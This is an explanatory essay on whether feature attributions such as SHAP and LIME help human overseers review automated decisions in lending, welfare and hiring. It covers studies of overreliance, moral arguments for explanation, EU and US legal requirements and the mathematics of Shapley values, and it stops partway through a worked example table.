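# Whether feature attributions help people oversee socially important automated decisions

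## Automated decisions, their human overseers and feature attributions

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or recommends using data about that person. Such systems grant or refuse credit, select welfare claims for investigation, sort job applications and suggest diagnoses. Some follow rules that officials wrote by hand. Others are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past cases and can combine inputs in ways that even their builders find hard to follow.

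The usual safeguard is a human overseer, who reviews the machine's decision or recommendation and can accept, change or reject it. To help with that review, many systems attach an explanation to the output, most commonly a feature attribution, which gives each of the model's inputs (its "features") a number for how much it pushed that result up or down. Experiments can test whether feature attributions improve oversight, but the answer depends a good deal on which part of the overseer's job is tested and what counts as success.

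### Two arrangements

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that worries about inadequate oversight arise both when an institution delegates a decision entirely to a machine and when a person makes the decision based on a machine's recommendation.

A refused phone contract in Austria is close to a pure case of delegation. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the European Union's highest court, a mobile operator turned a customer away because her credit standing was too low, relying on an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation. The contract cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), and it is hard to imagine a company paying an employee to study each file at that price.

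From April to July 2023, the City of Amsterdam piloted an algorithm called Smart Check on applications for social assistance. The algorithm used 15 data points to label each application "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy", and an employee of the city's enforcement department then checked the label.

The second arrangement can become the first without anyone deciding that it should. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. One of its examples is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the algorithm. This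 tendency to defer to a machine without enough checking is called automation bias.

Full delegation is rare, at least by design, in finance, the one sector with regular figures. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 55% of AI uses involved some degree of automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The next survey, published in October 2026, covered AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as give advice. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full used agents for decision support and 2% had given them broad autonomy. No more than 9% used them, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes. These figures count systems and firms, so they don't show how many decisions each system makes. They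 also describe how firms designed the process, which in Durham turned out to be a poor guide to what people did.

### One loan application

Suppose a bank uses a model to advise its loan officers. The numbers below are invented, but the set-up resembles published ones. The loan task in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) gives participants eleven inputs, including income, loan amount and whether the applicant has a credit history. *CredWise* (2026) describes a credit-risk system that supplies a prediction, an explanation and the relevant policy, and leaves the final lending decision to a human reviewer.

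The applicant's form supplies the bank's eleven inputs. From these, a model trained on past loans calculates a 31% chance that the applicant will default. Under the bank's policy, any score above 25% leads to a recommendation to refuse the loan. A separate program, the attribution method, then calculates the explanation. The average applicant at this bank scores 12%, and a bar chart on the officer's screen divides the difference of 19 percentage points among the inputs. Having no credit history adds 10 points, four months in the current job adds 8, and the size of the loan adds 5. A good income subtracts 3, and the other seven inputs together subtract 1.

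The officer can now refuse the loan or approve it against the recommendation. In its own bank-loan scenario, *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives a recent job change as an example of an exceptional circumstance that a loan officer should weigh. If the applicant has just left one permanent job for a better-paid one, the second-largest bar is useful because it shows that a good part of the high score comes from something that looks harmless in this case.

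The chart does not justify the officer subtracting the 8 points for short employment and approving the loan at 23%. Each bar is an average over many comparisons, and the model could give the same person with a longer job history a score quite different from 23%. The bars describe only the model's calculation, so they also do not show whether the model is right to penalise short employment so heavily, whether the income on the form is correct, or whether the applicant will repay.

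In outline, the program gets its bars by running the model many times with some inputs treated as absent and recording how the output changes. SHAP, the best-known family of methods, divides the result among the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near the one case. Naudot and colleagues, who favour the Shapley approach, say that all such methods are necessarily approximations and that the standard charts may be hard to interpret. They defend using the methods anyway, arguing that the mathematical principles are well established and that there is "at least some evidence" of usefulness.

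According to the Bank of England, 81% of UK financial firms that used AI in 2024 used some explanation method. The most common were feature importance, an overall ranking of a model's inputs, at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%.

### What an overseer has to judge

So far the officer has only had to judge whether one recommendation is right for one applicant. Oversight also includes noticing patterns. The model may keep underrating people who have just changed jobs, or refuse members of one ethnic group who would have repaid. Somebody also has to judge whether the bank should be using the system at all.

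A common division of oversight roles roughly matches these tasks. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. People who approve every case start rubber-stamping when the volume is high, those who monitor the system become less vigilant over time, and those who review aggregate figures notice harm to individuals late.

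An attribution chart for one case is most obviously suited to judging that case, and Smart Check illustrates how much such a chart leaves out. None of the model's 15 features referred explicitly to gender or racial background, but according to Lighthouse Reports, its designers knew that other features could correlate with demographic groups and act as proxies for them. A single applicant's chart would show such a feature as just another bar. The correlation becomes visible only across many applications, and only to someone who knows each applicant's group. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam records that even after a whole pilot, the analysis of bias was inconclusive, although there were fewer false positives (applications flagged without good reason) than under the old method.

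According to the project page, the model appeared to perform better in the pilot than the old way of working. However, a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, presented on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, reports that the city found the system still not fair and effective. Both can be true, because a model can outperform the old method and still be unfit for use. A lack of explanations was probably not the main obstacle, because Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model built so that people can see how it reaches a score.

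The overseer also differs from the decision subject, the person whom the decision is about, though both might look at the same bar chart. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's financial regulator, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm-assisted decision in five scenarios. Participants who got more information about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident that they could judge its decisions, but on average judged them worse. This is a warning for people who design explanations for overseers, but it is only indirect evidence, because a loan officer sees hundreds of files, can compare them and can change the outcome, whereas an applicant sees one file and can only complain. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research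 on human oversight has focused on the operator, and that it matters more whether the person being judged has room to understand and question the decision.

The other is the engineer who debugs the model. An engineer who sees an odd attribution can check the suspicion by looking through the training data, or by altering an input and running the model again. The overseer usually has only what is on the screen. The engineer often works for a different organisation. In the 2026 survey that DIGIT describes, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems and 53% of those that firms classed as highly material. An attribution that helps an engineer find a fault may therefore not help a loan officer.

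### What studies measure

Experimenters score people on several outcomes, and these need not move together.

One kind of experiment asks participants to predict the model's behaviour. The experimenter shows a participant a new applicant and asks what the model would recommend, or how the score would change if the applicant's income were higher. This tests understanding of the model, and a participant could predict every output correctly even if the model is usually wrong.

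Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. Measuring it requires cases with a known answer, such as old loans where the bank knows who repaid. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 16 of which reported decision accuracy.

Accuracy counts two kinds of mistake together. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Avoiding both is called appropriate reliance. Thirteen of the 22 studies measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that in other work, some researchers measure neither and check only whether the person and machine together do better than the person alone.

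Even these rates can mislead, because people can agree with a machine without relying on it. For example, an officer may have already decided to refuse before seeing the machine recommend refusal. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies asked participants to decide alone first, then let them revise the decision after seeing the advice. Researchers can then look only at cases where the person and the machine initially disagreed. About half of the studies measured what share of participants with wrong initial decisions switched after getting correct advice (relative AI reliance), and what share with correct initial decisions kept them after getting wrong advice (relative self-reliance).

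Questionnaires measure confidence, perceived clarity and trust. These impressions are easy to collect and affect whether people will use a system, but Raees and Papangelis warn that they do not necessarily show whether people rely on it appropriately. In the credit experiment, for example, participants were more confident but less accurate.

Whatever outcome a study measures, testing the effect of an explanation requires a prediction-only condition, in which a group sees the same cases and recommendations as the explanation group but no explanations. If participants are randomly assigned to the two groups, a difference between them beyond ordinary random variation is the effect of the explanation. Comparing people who receive explained recommendations with people working alone doesn't isolate this effect, because the recommendations alone may account for any improvement.

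In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with a machine's suggestion. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. Most participants also saw an attribution, shown as highlighting, text or a bar chart, but the overall gain is not evidence that the attributions helped. It pools all the groups, including 72 people who got no explanation, and participants would have scored about the same by simply following the suggestions, which were right in 11 of 15 cases (73%).

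The group without explanations allows a sounder comparison of how long people took to decide. The researchers estimated that participants took about 1.9 times as long over their final decision with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with text. Explanations therefore made people spend longer, but this doesn't show that they made people more accurate. The credit experiment had no group without explanations. Even its control group got an overview of the data available to the algorithm, so the results can be used to compare explanations with one another, but not with having no explanation.

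### A hundred cases

A prediction-only group is necessary, but comparing accuracy alone can still hide what matters most for oversight. Suppose a machine is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Because each case has only two possible answers, an overseer who rejects the machine's recommendation corrects an error in any of the 20 cases it got wrong and introduces one in any of the 80 it got right.

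Without explanations, the overseer accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the figures are 98% and 80%.

| | Prediction only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 76 | 78.4 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Correct final decisions, of 100 | 82 | 82.4 |

(The fractions are averages over many batches of 100.) Accuracy rises by 0.4 points. Underreliance falls from 5% to 2%, but overreliance rises from 70% to 80%, so the overseer catches only 20% of the machine's errors, down from 30%. A researcher who reported only accuracy would conclude that explanations helped slightly, even though they made the overseer a third less likely to catch an error.

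With explanations, the overseer defers more often, whether the machine is right or wrong, and agrees with it in 94.4 cases out of 100, up from 90. This raises accuracy because the machine makes four right recommendations for every wrong one. The gain therefore depends on how accurate the machine is. If it were right in only 75 of the 100 cases and the overseer behaved in exactly the same way, explanations would slightly lower accuracy, from 78.75 to 78.5. If it were right in 90, they would raise accuracy from 88.5 to 90.2. The explanations would be equally good in both settings, and in both the overseer would catch 20% of the machine's errors, down from 30% without explanations.

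Both kinds of mistake can hurt people. An officer who overrules a sound recommendation may refuse someone who would have repaid, so the fall in underreliance has some value. But a bank needs the officer only to catch wrong recommendations. It could prevent all needless overrides by removing the officer, and its decisions would then be right 80 times out of 100.

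## The argument that oversight requires explanations

In the example of a hundred cases, the overseer had to find 20 wrong recommendations without rejecting many of the 80 right ones. If the screen shows only a score and a recommendation, the wrong ones look just like the right ones. Many philosophers and legislators conclude that overseers need to know why the model produced each output. Their reasoning has four steps:

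1. An overseer must be able to reject a model's wrong outputs.
2. To reject a wrong output for a good reason, and not by luck, the overseer must know its grounds, meaning the information the model relied on and how much each piece counted.
3. An opaque model, one whose workings people cannot follow, does not show its grounds.
4. So somebody must explain an opaque model's outputs to the overseer.

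Premise 1 is close to a definition of oversight, and premise 3 is true of many machine-learning models, but premise 2 is too strong. If the form understates the applicant's income and the payslips show the true figure, the loan officer has a good reason to reject the recommendation, even without knowing how the model used income. Overseers in some public services have also caught errors without any explanation.

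The premise is more plausible for errors that a reviewer can't find by checking the inputs, such as a heavy penalty for short employment when the applicant has just moved to a better-paid job.

Even a sound version of the argument would only show that explanations are necessary. An overseer could have an accurate explanation and still approve a bad recommendation, because the explanation is hard to read or the next file is waiting. And nothing in the four steps mentions feature attributions. To conclude that attributions make oversight work, one needs at least two more premises:

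5. A feature attribution states the grounds of an output accurately enough.
6. An overseer who sees the attribution can tell wrong outputs from right ones better than an overseer who sees only the output.

Premise 5 is mainly about mathematics, and premise 6 is about people. A law that required attributions in particular would need a further defence, because other kinds of explanation exist, such as a summary of the model's rules or a statement of what would have changed the result. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, complain that technical papers on explanation methods simply assume the methods will meet the need that people cite to justify them.

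### Holding the overseer responsible

Baum and colleagues also give one of the most careful defences of the four steps, on moral grounds. In their example, Herbert is a human-resources manager whose company uses a hiring system. The system ranks April, a Black woman, too low for the shortlist because it is biased against Black women. If the system decides alone, there may be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The developers may have been unable to foresee this output, or may have built the least biased system possible. Baum and colleagues want to close the gap partly out of justice to April, and partly because people who can be blamed have an incentive to take care.

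Putting Herbert in charge of the final decision does not by itself close the gap. On a widely held view, people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. If someone flips a light switch and an unforeseeable fault electrocutes a neighbour, they are responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Likewise, Herbert knows he is rejecting April, but if an official body has accredited the system and he has no access to the grounds for its output, he is not in a position to know he is discriminating against her.

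An explanation could change that. If it shows that the system counted April's race against her, Herbert can see what he would be doing by accepting the recommendation. If it lists her college, hobbies and postcode, he may realise that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and then check how the system rated similar candidates. Baum and colleagues accept that this depends on his background knowledge, and say only that explanations make it easier to meet the condition for responsibility. Experiments can test whether people in Herbert's position do become suspicious.

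In a second version of the story, Herbert has already put April in his own top three when he learns that the system left her out. His reasons are good but not conclusive: she has excellent grades, relevant experience, a foreign language and work experience abroad. The system may be biased, or it may have found a pattern that he missed. Because he doesn't know the system's reasons, he can't weigh them against his own, so Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary. They argue that this creates a dilemma. The recommendation adds nothing when Herbert and the system agree or when his own reasons are conclusive. When they disagree and his reasons are not conclusive, it could improve his decision, but he can't use it responsibly without an explanation.

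The first half of the dilemma isn't quite right, because agreement from a reliable system can justify more confidence. But as the second half implies, an explanation would be most useful when Herbert and the system disagree. It should help him find out whether they disagree about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or about how those facts bear on the decision.

A bar chart is better suited to the first kind of disagreement. If the bar for work experience counts against April, Herbert can check whether the system has her employment history right. But in one possibility that Baum and colleagues describe, the system has found that people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. A chart might show her grades and languages counting against her, which would look absurd, and it would not show that the concern is how long she would stay. Baum and colleagues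 recommend "reason explanations", which give the considerations that led to a recommendation, much as a colleague would. They say that LIME's output is not itself a reason explanation but can be a good starting point for one.

This defence implies that once the explanation is on his screen, Herbert is in a position to know about the bias, and others can fairly blame him for accepting the recommendation. But if such explanations rarely help people notice bias, showing one to Herbert gives the company someone to blame without helping April.

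### What institutions owe the people they judge

Other moral arguments start from the person the decision is about. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to look after their own interests within an institution. This ability includes having a say in the institution's rules, adapting one's behaviour to them and getting mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong claim to it in institutions that have power over them and that they cannot realistically avoid. The right also applies where no computer is involved, because the problem is the institution's opacity. One of her examples is Josef K., who is arrested and executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without learning the charge.

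Vredenburgh thinks people are owed two kinds of explanation. To challenge a decision, they need to know the relevant rule and the reasons for it. To do better next time, they need to know what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about, such as repaying a loan. She distinguishes both from proposals to explain how a model's inputs relate to its output, which is what a bar chart of feature attributions shows.

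Vredenburgh discusses the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them after taking personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but Vredenburgh points out that most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. They would have needed the employer's reasons for thinking the test relevant to the job. An attribution would have been more like the friend's tip, because it would have shown what counted against Behm but not why it should count.

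The other case is the Australian government's system for detecting welfare overpayments, which assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or insecure work. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notice. A one-sentence description of the rule was more useful than a breakdown of one person's score would have been, because a bar labelled "income" on a chart would not have revealed the averaging.

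Vredenburgh allows for explanations of individual decisions. She thinks people need more personalised ones where mistakes are especially harmful, as they can be with credit. She cites tools that list a decision's criteria and their weights as evidence that explaining algorithms is affordable. More radically, she holds that an institution may not use an opaque procedure at all if people have no chance to understand how to comply with the rules and the decision seriously harms them or withholds something they are entitled to.

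Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that there is no such right in most cases, or for most kinds of explanation. Seth Lazar's view is closer to Vredenburgh's. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a summary of his work, he argues that the public must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. This dispute matters less for overseers than for the people subject to the decisions, because a bank that owed its applicants no explanation would still want its officers to catch the model's mistakes.

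Both groups need explanations when someone appeals, because the appeal usually goes to an overseer. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes the practical argument that people who don't know why a system decided against them cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken result. Vredenburgh notes that explaining why someone lost their benefits won't overturn the decision unless there is an appeals process.

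### What the law requires

The main EU laws on this subject are the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the use of personal data. The AI Act regulates AI systems and has its strictest rules for "high-risk" ones, which include many used in employment, credit and public services. In the Act (European Commission online edition), *Article 13* covers the information suppliers give to deployers (the organisations that use a system), *Article 14* covers human oversight, *Article 26* covers deployers' duties and *Article 86* covers explanations for the people affected. US credit law has for decades required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes those rules in detail.

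| Provision | For whom | What it requires | Explanation method named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret and use its output, with instructions on accuracy, risks and limitations | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer | The means to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, and override or stop the system | None |
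| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseer | Competence, training, authority and support | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision subject | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Decision subject | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and about its significance and consequences | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision subject | No significant decision by automated processing alone, with exceptions; where the exception is a contract or consent, a right to human intervention and to contest the decision | None |
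| US Regulation B | Refused credit applicant | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | None required; official guidance suggests two |

None of these provisions mentions SHAP, LIME or feature attributions in general. The EU's explicit right to an explanation of a decision belongs to the person affected by the decision, not the overseer. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret an output correctly, taking into account "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Article 13 requires information on a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A supplier could argue that it meets both articles by training overseers to understand what a 31% risk score means and when the model tends to fail, without explaining individual scores.

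The AI Act also treats oversight as one safeguard among several. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a supplier has met the Act's other requirements. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), those requirements include risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness.

The overseers' protections do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 86 was not postponed and has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that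 define those systems were also postponed, so it is unclear how much anyone can use it now. The article also has a threshold, since a recital (an introductory note that guides interpretation), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* reproduces, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output.

The GDPR is already in force, but lawyers have argued for years about what it requires. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes the controversy over whether its promise of "meaningful information about the logic involved" amounts to a right to an explanation. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have settled much of this. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so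 a company can't escape Article 22 simply by having someone else act on the score. In a non-binding opinion in the same case, the court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, read Article 15 as covering both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result, according to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society.

In February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in the case of the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract. It held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. That would be a counterfactual explanation. A feature attribution does not supply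 one, because the size of a feature's attribution is not the amount by which the score would change if the feature were different.

Regulators enforce these duties. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025) describes a company that rejected people by algorithm, without human oversight, and did not give sufficient reasons when they asked. However, in November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22, partly to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in summer 2026, after the AI Act changes had become law.

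### Principal reasons and their hidden assumptions

The American rules come closest to prescribing a calculation. A lender that refuses credit must state the actual principal reasons, in practice no more than four. The regulation's sample form lists reasons such as "length of employment" and "no credit file". The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or how much it would have to change for the application to succeed.

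The official guidance suggests two ways to find the reasons, both designed for scorecards that award points for each factor. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for credit history and 12 for length of employment. If all applicants average 40 and 38 on these factors, the applicant's larger shortfall is in credit history (30 points, compared with 26 for employment). If those who just passed average 20 and 34, the larger shortfall is in employment (22 points, compared with 10 for credit history). When only four of eleven factors can be listed, the comparison group can determine which reasons the applicant sees. Barocas and colleagues note that it is unclear whether lenders use either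 method.

They group principal reasons with counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have been approved with $5,000 more income", because both pick out a few features and leave out the rest. They argue that such explanations are useful only under four easily overlooked assumptions.

Explanations that tell people which features to change assume that each change corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who hears that income was too low may find a better-paid job, but this resets the length of employment, which the model also counts, and the bank may refuse again. An applicant who waits for a raise improves on both features and may need less extra income than the explanation suggested. The explanations also assume that the data alone can put different features on a common scale. Whether $5,000 a year is a bigger change than six more months in a job depends on the applicant's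 life, and the spread of incomes and job lengths among past applicants isn't enough to determine this. Another assumption is that the features don't matter to other parts of the person's life. Finally, the explanations assume that the model is stable over time, has only two possible outcomes, and responds to each feature in a consistent direction.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that whoever chooses which features to highlight gains power over the applicant. A lender can choose the features it thinks best for the applicant, which is paternalistic, or those that suit itself. Giving many varied explanations would reduce this power but eventually reveal the model, which companies want to keep secret.

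Much of this critique concerns applicants looking for advice, and a loan officer doesn't need to know how the applicant could earn more. But the problems of comparison and selection also apply to the officer. An officer who sees only the four largest of eleven bars depends on someone's choice of what "large" means and what to leave out.

### Is an explanation necessary?

Several critics reject the claim that oversight requires explanations. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argues that medicine often does without them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they were justified because experience and testing had shown that it was effective. On this view, a hospital should ask whether a diagnostic system has proved accurate on patients like its own. Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability*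 (2020), argues more generally that people want to understand models in order to achieve other goals, which they can often achieve more directly. For example, an auditor can look for discrimination by examining the training data and comparing outcomes between groups.

Baum and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They agree that track records can sometimes settle a disagreement between a person and a system. But they reply that the two may have equally good records, and that in tasks such as hiring it can be hard to tell who was right. Lending has a similar problem, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

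Even complete track records for the model and the officer don't show which of them is right in a particular case. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, an officer working alone is right on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average they agree on 62 cases and disagree on 38. Of those 38, the model is right on 24 and the officer on 14. An officer who knows both records has a good reason to defer in every disagreement, so the choice isn't arbitrary. But always deferring leads to 80 correct decisions, the same number the model would get alone. An officer who could tell which disagreements the model had wrong would get 94 right.

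So London is right that a good record can justify relying on a system, but an overseer can't use that record to decide which outputs to reject. That takes information about the particular case, which might come from an explanation, a phone call to the applicant's employer, or a warning that the model does badly on people who have recently moved. In place of step 4, the argument for explanations therefore supports the weaker conclusion that overseers need some way to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and that explanations are one candidate.

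Zerilli and colleagues object on different grounds in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They argue that algorithms should offer the sort of reasons that people give one another, and that demanding more is a double standard because human reasoning is opaque too. A judge or a loan officer can state reasons, but nobody can inspect the mental process behind them, and the stated reasons may be rationalisations.

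This is a good reply to anyone who demands a full account of how a model works. It is weaker against the two moral arguments. Vredenburgh's right to explanation covers human bureaucracies and requires high-level rules, not a record of the process. Baum and colleagues also accept simplified explanations, noting that people's reasons for their own actions are useful approximations of something far more complex. Still, Herbert can ask a colleague what she meant, which he can't do with a bar chart. And when one model handles every application, a hidden mistake affects everyone it applies to, whereas fifty loan officers make partly different mistakes.

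Cynthia Rudin accepts that people should be able to understand high-stakes decisions, but she opposes relying on separate explanations of opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, the model would be unnecessary. She also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate on the kind of structured data that banks and courts use. If a short list of rules or a simple points system predicts loan default equally well, the bank should use that, and premise 3 no longer applies.

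The usual reply to Rudin is that simple models are sometimes less accurate. Vredenburgh, for example, thinks banning complex models everywhere would do too much harm because accurate predictions can help to distribute benefits fairly. The trade-off has to be judged case by case, and Rudin's proposal seems a sensible default where a simple model does as well. However, the proposal leaves open whether an overseer can tell when the model is wrong. Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model of the kind Rudin favours, and the city still had to test it to find out whether it was fair.

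### Is an explanation enough?

Ben Green's criticism of human oversight policies applies to both interpretable and opaque models. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight required of them. He argues that such policies can do harm, because the presence of a human makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shifts responsibility from the agency that chose it to the employee who uses it.

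Under premise 1, an overseer must be able to reject wrong outputs. Green questions the assumption that any available person can, with or without an explanation. Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires more than a person in the loop. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, and Article 14 requires the system's design to enable them to do the job. These are better conditions than many overseers have had. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a system could come with clear charts and well-trained staff who still approve most of its mistakes.

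Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. For a bank that relies on attributions, this would mean showing that its officers reject more of the model's wrong recommendations when they see the charts, without rejecting many more of the right ones.

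## What attribution methods calculate and what a user can infer

Premise 5 of the argument for attributions was that a feature attribution is an accurate enough account of the grounds for an output. Whether this is true depends on what the bars on the chart measure, which is easiest to see in a model with two inputs.

### Dividing a score between income and debt

Suppose a model uses income and debt to score applicants from 0 to 1 on how likely they are to repay. The average score is 0.50, and an applicant with a high income and heavy debts scores 0.30. The attribution has to divide the difference of −0.20 between the two inputs.

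To do this, the attribution method also needs the model's score with only the applicant's income (0.70) and with only the debt (0.40). Adding income first raises the score by 0.20, and then adding debt lowers it by 0.40. Adding debt first lowers the score by 0.10, and then adding income lowers it by another 0.10. Shapley values average each feature's changes over the possible orders, so income receives +0.05 and debt receives −0.25. These add up to −0.20, the total change in the score.

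Once the applicant's debt is known, adding the income lowers the score by 0.10. The bar for income is +0.05 only because the average includes an order in which income is added before debt. A loan officer who sees that bar will probably conclude that income helped this applicant, even though the form contains both values and the officer never has the income without the debt.

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published the general rule in 1953. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company that has to divide its profit among employees, when the profit depends on who comes to work that day. For *n* inputs, the formula is:

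φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the attribution for input *i*, and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs. *v(S)* is the score when only the inputs in *S* are present, so the last bracket is the change in score when *i* is added. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, each of the two changes gets a weight of one half.

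*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) lists the properties, or axioms, that make this rule attractive:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the whole amount to be divided.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that make the same difference to every set get the same attribution.
- **Null player:** an input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two other scores, each input's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two.

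Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy all four axioms. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP using a closely related uniqueness result. The axioms are reasonable requirements for dividing a total, but none of them guarantees that a positive attribution means a higher feature value would raise the score, or even that the applicant's actual value raised it.

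### Making the calculation affordable

Each extra input doubles the number of sets. The bank's eleven inputs form 2,048 sets, which a computer can handle, but 79 inputs would form about 6 × 10²³. Most programs therefore estimate the values from a sample. One common procedure shuffles the inputs into a random order, switches them one by one from a past applicant's values to the current applicant's, and records how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this with new orders and new past applicants, then averages the changes for each input.

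Sampling adds random error to the chart. In the income example, ten random orders should give income about +0.05, but if only three of the ten start with income, the average is −0.01. Income's bar has a 17% chance of being negative. Larger samples reduce this error, and so does pairing each order with its reverse, which Chen and colleagues recommend as simple and effective.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, samples sets of inputs and estimates the attributions by linear regression. Interventional TreeSHAP can calculate one version of the Shapley values exactly for models built from decision trees, which are common in lending. Sampling error is therefore manageable, but the choice of *v(S)* is harder because more computing power can't resolve it.

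### What it means for an input to be absent

Most models can't run with an input missing, so an attribution method that treats debt as absent has to substitute another debt value. The values it substitutes are called the background distribution, and they can change even whether an attribution is positive or negative.

Suppose the income and debt model gives these scores:

| | Light debts | Heavy debts |
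|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| High income | 0.80 | 0.30 |

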